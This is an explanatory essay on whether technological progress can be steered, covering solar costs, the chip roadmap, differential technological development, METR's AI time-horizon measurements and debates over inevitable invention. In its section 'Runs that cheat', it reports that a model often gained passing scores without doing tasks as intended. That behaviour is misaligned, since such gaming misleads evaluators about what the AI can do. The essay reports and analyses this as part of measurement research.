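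Wind power shows that neither time nor production lowers every cost. Turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. If that cost does not fall, wind electricity will never cost much less than $35 per megawatt-hour. A government that wants cheaper wind electricity may do better to look for easier ways of installing turbines than to buy more of them.

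### The chip industry's roadmap

The chip industry's published plans support Randy Isaac's suggestion that Moore's law was a set of expectations. In 1992 American chip companies began to publish a joint plan for future generations of chips, and by the end of the decade companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined them. The roadmap looked about 15 years ahead. For each generation, it listed how small the parts of a chip would have to be and what materials and machines this required, and it marked in red the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

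Companies needed a plan because no single firm makes everything required to produce a chip. A company that spends years developing a sharper lens will lose its money if the light source, the chemicals or the measuring equipment are not ready at the same time. A shared schedule let each supplier invest, expecting the others to do the same. Gordon Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew how fast it had to move to keep up.

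Scheduling an advance did not guarantee it, though. The roadmap projected that factories would move to larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, in about 2012, but they never did. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts how the trend also slowed, with the doubling time going from one year to two. If expectations alone had set the pace, companies would have had little reason to accept a slower one.

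Keeping to the schedule also took more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The curve stayed smooth because companies kept adding researchers. A forecaster who looked only at the curve would have predicted the chips correctly but missed how much they depended on a growing effort that companies could have stopped.

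### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Nick Bostrom accepts much of the case for inevitability. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. But he thinks the order in which technologies arrive still matters. His principle of differential technological development, which he introduced in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

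The order in which two technologies arrive can change the total risk, even if both arrive eventually. Suppose advanced nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the total is 20 per cent.

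These numbers are invented, and a small change reverses the answer. If the extra years before superintelligence let researchers halve its risk to 10 per cent, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 19 per cent. Bostrom discusses both effects. According to his principle, the order in which technologies arrive matters, but people still need good estimates to choose an order.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and governments. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the dangerous technology itself, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

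Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put more weight on speeding up certain technologies. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he argued for those that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, secure software and better ways of checking claims online. One attraction of this approach is that nobody needs the power to stop others from building things. But by January 2025 he was also discussing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, which suggests that he did not want to rely on defence always staying ahead of attack.

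### Whether solar power is an example

Drago presents renewable energy as one of the best examples of differential technological development. Solar power clearly fits the part about speeding up a substitute. The wartime study makes it plausible that large orders reduce costs, and the research on Chinese cities supports this for solar panels. Without those decisions, cheap solar power would probably have arrived later.

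Solar power fits the rest of the principle much less well. People had been burning coal on an industrial scale for well over a century before solar power became competitive, so the protection did not come first. Cheap solar power has not stopped the growth of coal use either, since the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Solar power is better evidence that people can speed up a replacement for something harmful than that they can have protection ready in time.

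The funders did not share a plan either. Satellite builders wanted a lightweight power source, the American government wanted to use less imported oil, and Chinese cities wanted jobs and exports. German supporters of the 2000 law, however, wanted to replace coal and nuclear power, which makes Germany the best example of deliberate steering. The result depended on all of them, and few were trying to change the order in which technologies arrived.

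Government backing does not always make a technology cheaper. American nuclear power became more expensive despite decades of generous public support. Solar panels may have responded better because they are small, nearly identical and easy to make in huge numbers, so manufacturers get many chances to improve them. Anyone who hopes to repeat solar's success with a protective technology should ask whether it has these features.

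Dual use is a problem for the whole principle. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to behave, came partly from researchers who wanted to make AI safer. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought more money into the race to build stronger models. It is hard to say whether work on the method should be sped up or slowed down. For programs that find software flaws, giving defenders access first may help, since they can make repairs before attackers get the program.

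Funders can also be wrong about what is safe. In the late 1920s, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators to replace gases that were poisonous or caught fire. They were an ideal substitute by the standards of the time, and scientists did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. In 1980, the sociologist David Collingridge described the general problem that people do not know what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Protective technologies have the same problem, although it is less serious when the danger is well understood, as it was with coal.

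If one country stops working on a dangerous technology, others may make up for it. Its researchers may move abroad, and its rivals may see an opportunity to get ahead. For example, if a country that does 20 per cent of the world's research on the technology stops, and others make up three-quarters of the loss, world research on it falls by only 5 per cent.

Speeding up a protective technology is less exposed to this, because it helps when knowledge crosses borders. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that differences between countries in the cost of installing solar panels mostly fade within about seven years, probably because countries learn from each other. Governments may still spend less once they see someone else paying. But German electricity users paid for panels that later became cheap for everyone, even though most countries had never agreed to help.

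## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's series of 50% time horizons, which runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, is the best record of AI's abilities over time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart of this series has helped persuade investors that AI will be profitable and has also helped campaigners who want to slow AI down. The chart may therefore have sped the trend up in some ways and slowed it in others.

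### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

To find out how long a task is, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. The professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project,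 so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and probably less for someone who already knows the project.

The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimates imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve then gives these values.

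| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |

The 50 per cent chance is an average across tasks of a given length, and an AI may be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI can work alone. When an AI succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

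METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the best models of their time and draws a straight line through the points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that line puts the 50% horizon at a month of human work (167 hours) in about 2030.

### A hindcast from February 2025

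Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the current suite. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. If the horizon doubles every D days, it should have grown by a factor of 2^(346/D) between the two releases.

| Doubling time | Models used to fit it | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (about seven months) | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
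| 165 days | From 2023, old suite | 4.3 hours |
| 131 days | From 2023, current suite | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | From 2024, current suite | 15 hours |

METR measured 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast from the long-run trend. Over those 346 days the horizon doubled about every 97 days.

Only the top row is a real forecast. METR published the other rates in January 2026, using models released as late as November 2025, so those rates mostly describe the year they appear to predict. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. A forecaster who used that faster rate in March 2025 would have predicted between 5 and 14 hours.

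Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of cost. For the length of tasks that AI can complete, however, a forecast based on six years of data was less accurate than one based on a single year, probably because conditions had changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first model trained to reason step by step before answering, and other companies soon copied the method. Extending the six-year trend meant assuming that nobody would find a faster way to improve the models.

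The measurements are too rough to settle the exact rate. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the slow forecast, which follows the seven-month trend, gives 5.6 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two either way, which would put the low end for Opus 4.6 at about 6 hours, still slightly above the forecast.

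Between these dates, METR also corrected an error in its fitting program, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat and inflated the horizons of strong models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that removing the penalty on 3 March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 60-minute figure and the doubling times predate it. Recalculating the doubling times with the correction would probably make the two fastest slightly longer.

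Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. By that spring the seven-month trend implied about four.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

Ge and colleagues fitted a simple S-curve to METR's series, which gave a much lower prediction. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. On the old suite, which they used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

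Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a METR post from December 2025, put the model at 289 minutes on the same older task suite. Ge and colleagues dated their preprint February 2026, but their data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5. This measurement alone could not refute the curve, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 went down to 110 minutes.

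Opus 4.6's result is harder to explain away. METR measured it only on the current suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. The largest increase was GPT-5's, at 55 per cent, and raising the S-curve's ceiling by that much puts it at about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or just over seven if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. Also correcting for errors in the task lengths brings it down to between five and five and a half hours, about level with the adjusted ceiling. But Mythos was well above the adjusted ceiling, so the simple S-curve's ceiling was almost certainly too low.

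The S-curve fit so well because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. METR measures errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. In minutes, a 10 per cent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was only seconds, so the S-curve was in effect fitted to the last few models. METR had warned against estimating a ceiling from the early part of a curve.

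Their two-part model survives. It multiplies the S-curves for basic ability and reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The two γs are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. While both components are rising, their product grows faster than either, and when one levels off, the other can keep it growing. Ge and colleagues dated the inflection points to November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, so under this model growth should slow from about now unless someone finds a third component.

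Kurzweil similarly described computing as a chain of S-curves, but he expected the next one to arrive on time. Ge and colleagues leave the question of whether it will to people who know the technology. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. Jonas Moss (2026) similarly concluded in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that several growth curves fit the record as a whole.

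### Too few long tasks

METR's suite lacks tasks hard enough to test the exponential model against the two-part model, even though their forecasts separate after July 2026. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 207 days would give a horizon of about 27 hours by early October 2026, and a doubling time of 89 days would give about 80 hours. The suite cannot distinguish between these horizons, or reliably tell either from a plateau at 20 hours.

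METR's long tasks are also the least well measured. People have completed only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more under timed conditions. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of experts' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the lengths of the tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

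The fitting method can also give a strictly better model a shorter time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

A few tasks can have a large influence on a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks in the old suite took between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress happened. Their topics were public, so a company could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. Leaving out the public tasks changes most 50% horizons by no more than 10 per cent, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40 per cent, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not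 trained on any of them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

None of this undermines the claim that horizons have grown enormously since 2019. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, stresses in METR (2026) that the slope over several orders of magnitude is much more certain than any particular model's horizon. Whether GPT-2 managed half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the series can show a trend over years but not over months. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the later model was plainly better.

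### Runs that cheat

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Sol often cheated, meaning it got a passing score without doing the task as intended, and METR got three very different estimates depending on how it counted those runs (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
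| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not meaningful |

Counting a cheating run as a failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving these runs out removes the data from several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual scoring rule would place Sol level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, which would look like a slowdown. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so Sol cannot count as evidence for a plateau.

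### The 80% horizon

Few employers would hand over work that had an even chance of failing. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which comes from the same fitted curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon by making the curve shallower. Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon of recent models by up to 100%. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude, and a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with how he calculated them.

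The trends for the two horizons have been very similar, so choosing 80 per cent mostly delays the forecast. At a doubling time of 131 days, a tenfold gap takes about 14 months to close. But some jobs need success rates above 98 per cent, and nobody can measure a horizon at that level yet. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them broken or unfair, because if 2 per cent were faulty, even a perfect model would never reach 99 per cent.

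### A changing ruler

When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no new model had appeared. The estimates for early versions of GPT-4 went down and those for recent models went up. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models measured on both suites. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between their horizons were typically 1.2 times as large on the new suite, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

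So part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of task suite. The new suite may well be better, as METR thinks, but forecasters should not treat the two sets of figures as one series. With seven models, the size of the effect is uncertain, and Costa's interval runs from almost no change in slope to 1.39.

Costa also found that METR had produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample. Those 52 results share tasks and scoring methods, so if METR's tasks favour AI in some way, all of them may be wrong in the same direction.

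The lack of data on computing power matters more for the question of steering. Only seven of his 62 systems had both a published horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. None of the closed models from 2026 in his sample had such an estimate. Researchers could at least try to separate the effect of effort from that of time for solar panels and armoured cars, but they mostly lack the data on effort to do so for the leading AI models.

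In October, Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

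This makes some of the growth after GPT-4 less impressive than it looked, because GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and its successors still had to get through that easy range of task lengths. But the growth also appears in a general ability score that Nguyen and Fithian calculated for each model without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, the scores followed METR's horizons almost exactly. They warn that this relationship may not hold for tasks longer than a day, which every current forecast extends to.

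### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI measures progress with its Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the results that the models have in common. Its units are arbitrary, but it can keep rising when a single test becomes too easy, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

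Using data up to December 2025, Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. From there, a rise of 15 points a year would put the best score at about 166 in early September 2026, while the earlier rate would put it between 158 and 159. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month, scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model.

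This is the best evidence so far against a general levelling-off in the summer of 2026, though it comes from one model on a different scale. Like METR's series, it also shows a change of pace in 2024. A forecaster who used the older rate would have predicted too little progress on both measures, while one who noticed the change would have done well for at least a year. The new rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the computing budget. Companies can increase a small budget item very quickly, but a large one only about as fast as the whole budget. They can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026.

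### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters did not underestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The forecast behind it allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forum user, tdko, pointed out that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the superexponential line reached four hours by the end of the year. No model METR measured came close, and Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland later graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that ratio held, an event two years into the scenario would take about three years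 to arrive.

The long-run trend was therefore too slow for 2025 and the scenario was too fast. But a small acceleration is hard to see in the data and has a large effect on forecast dates. Suppose one doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under six years. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time, this happens in nearly twelve years. Kwa notes that changing the corresponding assumption in a later model by Kokotajlo's group can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

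### Expert panels

Panels of experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI specialist expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

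Survey forecasts of more distant events have changed a lot in a short time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, cites a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in the equivalent survey a year earlier. The date for the full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116. Respondents presumably think full automation is much harder, or expect employers to be slow to automate, but rewording a question can also shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

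These are poor grounds for simply moving an expert's date closer. An expert who underestimates AI's scores in mathematics may also overestimate how much those scores matter elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues emphasise that few forecasts in this field have reached their target dates, so there is little evidence on whether people who predict benchmarks well also predict larger changes well.

### From long tasks to superintelligence

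The horizon must double just under four more times to go from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a month of human work. It would reach a month in January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in June 2027 if it takes 131 days, and in the spring of 2028 if it takes 207 days. All three dates are earlier than the original forecast of 2030. An AI with a one-month horizon would have an even chance of completing a self-contained programming project that would take a competent newcomer a month.

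Most month-long work involves colleagues, changing instructions and results that no program can score. METR's suite has no tasks in which the AI has to go back and forth with a person, so Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback throughout. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the remaining human work, because the AI may need help half as often, but each failure is likely to be more complicated to fix.

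Programming is also one of the things AI does best. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, using weaker data, and reported similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both horizons double every seven months, screen work is three to four years behind software. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

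A forecast of superintelligence needs at least two further assumptions: that AI will become strong in nearly all intellectual work, and that it will go far beyond the best people. The time-horizon trend gives some support to the first, since time horizons seem to be growing exponentially in several fields, but very little to the second. METR compares AI with skilled contractors, and Kwa thinks that top engineers would be faster. More fundamentally, a task's length is the time a person needs to do it, so a task that nobody can do has no length. If an AI completed every task in the suite, its time horizon would not show whether the AI was as good as a competent contractor or far better than any human.

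## The argument that the future of AI is already fixed

AI's time horizons grew in years when companies were spending heavily to improve AI, so the trend cannot show what would happen if they chose to stop or to build something else. Barnett and colleagues argue that such choices hardly matter. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. Step by step, their argument is:

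1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. People who know nothing of each other's work often invent the same thing at about the same time, so inventions arrive soon after they become possible.
3. Isolated societies develop similar technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. Bans fail when a technology offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
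5. AI that can do whole jobs without human help is a technology of this kind.
6. People will therefore build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

The three writers end their essay by inviting software engineers to join their company, Mechanize, and help automate labour. An engineer who worries that the work is harmful may be more willing to take it if they believe someone else would do it anyway. Drago calls the belief in inevitability the company's most effective recruiting tactic. The company's interest in the argument is a good reason to check its steps, but doesn't make it wrong.

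Inventions depend on earlier ones, but they can still arrive in many different orders. If one invention makes four others possible, and none of those four depends on another, the four can come in 24 different orders. Drago gives the example of cyberattack and cyberdefence. Both need computer networks, but he sees no reason why the means of attack must come first.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way of making aluminium with electricity. In 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other. Barnett and colleagues cite both cases and quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that such "multiples" were the norm in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

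Kevin Kelly, who also criticised Kurzweil's curves, collects much more evidence in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, in which 46 per cent believed that someone had beaten them to a result once or twice, and another 16 per cent said this had happened three or more times. He also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied 1,546 cases and found that the number of discoverers per discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce.

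Kelly takes this as a sign that discoverers are interchangeable, but the same pattern implies that people miss many discoveries. If a possible discovery has λ discoverers on average, the chance that it has none is e^(−λ), and there should be λ/3 times as many triples as doubles. Merton's collection of 264 multiples included 179 doubles and 51 triples, so λ is about 0.85. The chance that nobody makes a given discovery is then 43 per cent, and almost two-thirds of the discoveries people make have only one discoverer.

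Merton answered that scientists often drop a project when someone else publishes the result, so many discoveries with one discoverer would have had several if the news had travelled more slowly. That would make the true λ higher. Besides, a discovery that everyone misses in one decade can still be made in the next.

The claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible is harder to test, because nobody has a list of the things people could have invented but didn't. Some inventions clearly came late. The first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper, which a doctor could have made centuries earlier. A defender of the claim could reply that medicine was not ready for the stethoscope, but if "ready" covers whatever was missing until the day of the invention, no invention can count as late.

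Allan Dafoe gives a better reason to expect some breakthroughs within a limited period. He heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the basic ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once the price fell, any doctoral student could experiment with them, so someone was very likely to find what worked.

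A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a breakthrough has an average of 0.1 discoverers in the first year it is possible, and this number doubles every year as computing gets cheaper. The chance that someone has made the breakthrough is 10 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after three and about 95 per cent after five. The table shows how changes at the start affect the time it takes to reach a 50 per cent chance.

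| Change | Years until an even chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Nine out of ten researchers stop | 6 |
| Computing stops getting cheaper | 7 |
| Both | 69 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, losing nine-tenths of the researchers delays the breakthrough by only about three years, because cheaper computing soon makes up for them. If computing also stops getting cheaper, the same loss delays the breakthrough by a lifetime. Arrival within a few years is therefore a safe forecast only as long as companies keep paying for better chips.

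Barnett and colleagues give an example from AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that people's decisions made this possible. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not think it would succeed.

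Any of these decisions could plausibly have moved the date by a few years. Drago goes further, saying they brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. This shows that experts changed their minds, but not how much each decision contributed. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so it seems unlikely that general AI would have come decades later without these decisions.

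Simultaneous invention is also better evidence about individuals than about governments. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult would still have found the process. But their case cannot show what would have happened if their countries had agreed to stop such research, because neither tried.

It also doesn't show that the form or use of an invention is fixed. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived a formula for a nuclear chain reaction. According to Kelly, they wrote it differently and made different assumptions, and four treated it as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

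Kelly concludes that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but the details are not. He gives an estimate, based on a remark by the inventor Danny Hillis, that for every 10,000 people who think of a possibility, about ten get a device to work reliably and one persuades the world to adopt it. If this holds for AI, machines that do intellectual work could be inevitable while people remain free to decide who controls them and what goals they have. Those are details in Kelly's sense, but they may matter more than anything else about the technology.

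### The same order on different continents

Kelly's strongest evidence about order comes from prehistory. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 inventions that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas made 22 of them too. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the inventions appeared in each region. He got a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 means exactly the same order.

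A rough order is enough to produce these figures, so they are weaker evidence of a fixed order than they look. Suppose the 53 inventions fall into four eras of equal size, which every region goes through in the same sequence, and the order within each era is completely random. The expected rank correlation between two regions is 1 − 1/4², or 0.94. We can't tell from Kelly's data whether the order was this loose or much stricter. Each era would last thousands of years, while people who want to change the order of AI inventions are usually thinking of a few years.

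Some of the inventions may not be independent either. People reached the Americas from Asia, and they brought their tools with them.

Kelly also predicted from the idea of a fixed sequence that poor countries could not skip stages. In 2010 he wrote that mobile phones were not replacing landlines, because copper wires were being installed wherever mobile phones spread. India now has more than a billion mobile connections and only a few tens of millions of fixed lines, so most of its phone users skipped landlines, which Kelly thought they would need.

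Barnett and colleagues rely on a comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been out of contact for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, stone monuments, the number zero and a hereditary nobility. But a list of differences would be just as easy to write. The Aztecs had no iron tools. Farther south, the Incas ran an empire of millions without writing, keeping records on knotted cords. And zero came to the Spanish from India through Arab mathematicians, so they did not invent it themselves.

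Drago also cites the wheel, which the essay lists among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Mesoamericans put wheels on small toys and built long, straight roads, but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have used handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas.

The llamas do not help his case much, since they lived thousands of kilometres away in the Andes, where many roads had steps. The wheelbarrow is a stronger example than he makes it seem. Europeans had carts for more than 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe. Such a long delay in adopting a simple and useful device, in a society that already used wheels every day, is hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions follow quickly once they are possible.

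Barnett and colleagues could answer that the Aztecs' choice did not last, because the Spanish conquered them within two years and brought carts. That is a fair answer, but it shifts the argument from how inventions arise to what happens to societies that lack them.

### Competition without a law of progress

Dafoe explains how this happens without assuming that technology has a direction of its own. A new technology only opens a door, and any group may decline to go through. But if one group adopts the technology and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours must adopt it too or risk losing their resources to that group. In Dafoe's words, "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." Over centuries, the ways of life that survive are those that compete well, whether or not anyone would have chosen them.

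This works even without a war, because governments imagine how one would go and adopt the weapons they think they would need. Aircraft designers similarly test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash an aeroplane to find out that it fails.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Farmers kept thousands of old matchlocks to scare animals off their crops, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology, but Japanese guns hardly improved for two centuries. Then in 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do, and said he would return. Within 15 years a revolution had replaced the shogun with a government determined to modernise, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

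Japan's choice to do without better guns lasted until someone who had them could reach the country. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the open plains of Asia would have faced better-armed rivals far sooner.

The pressure therefore depends on several conditions. The technology must help in whatever the groups are competing for. At least one group that can threaten the others or take their customers must adopt it. The groups must also be unable to agree to hold back, or unable to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened a great deal in modern times, although warnings about national security still influence governments.

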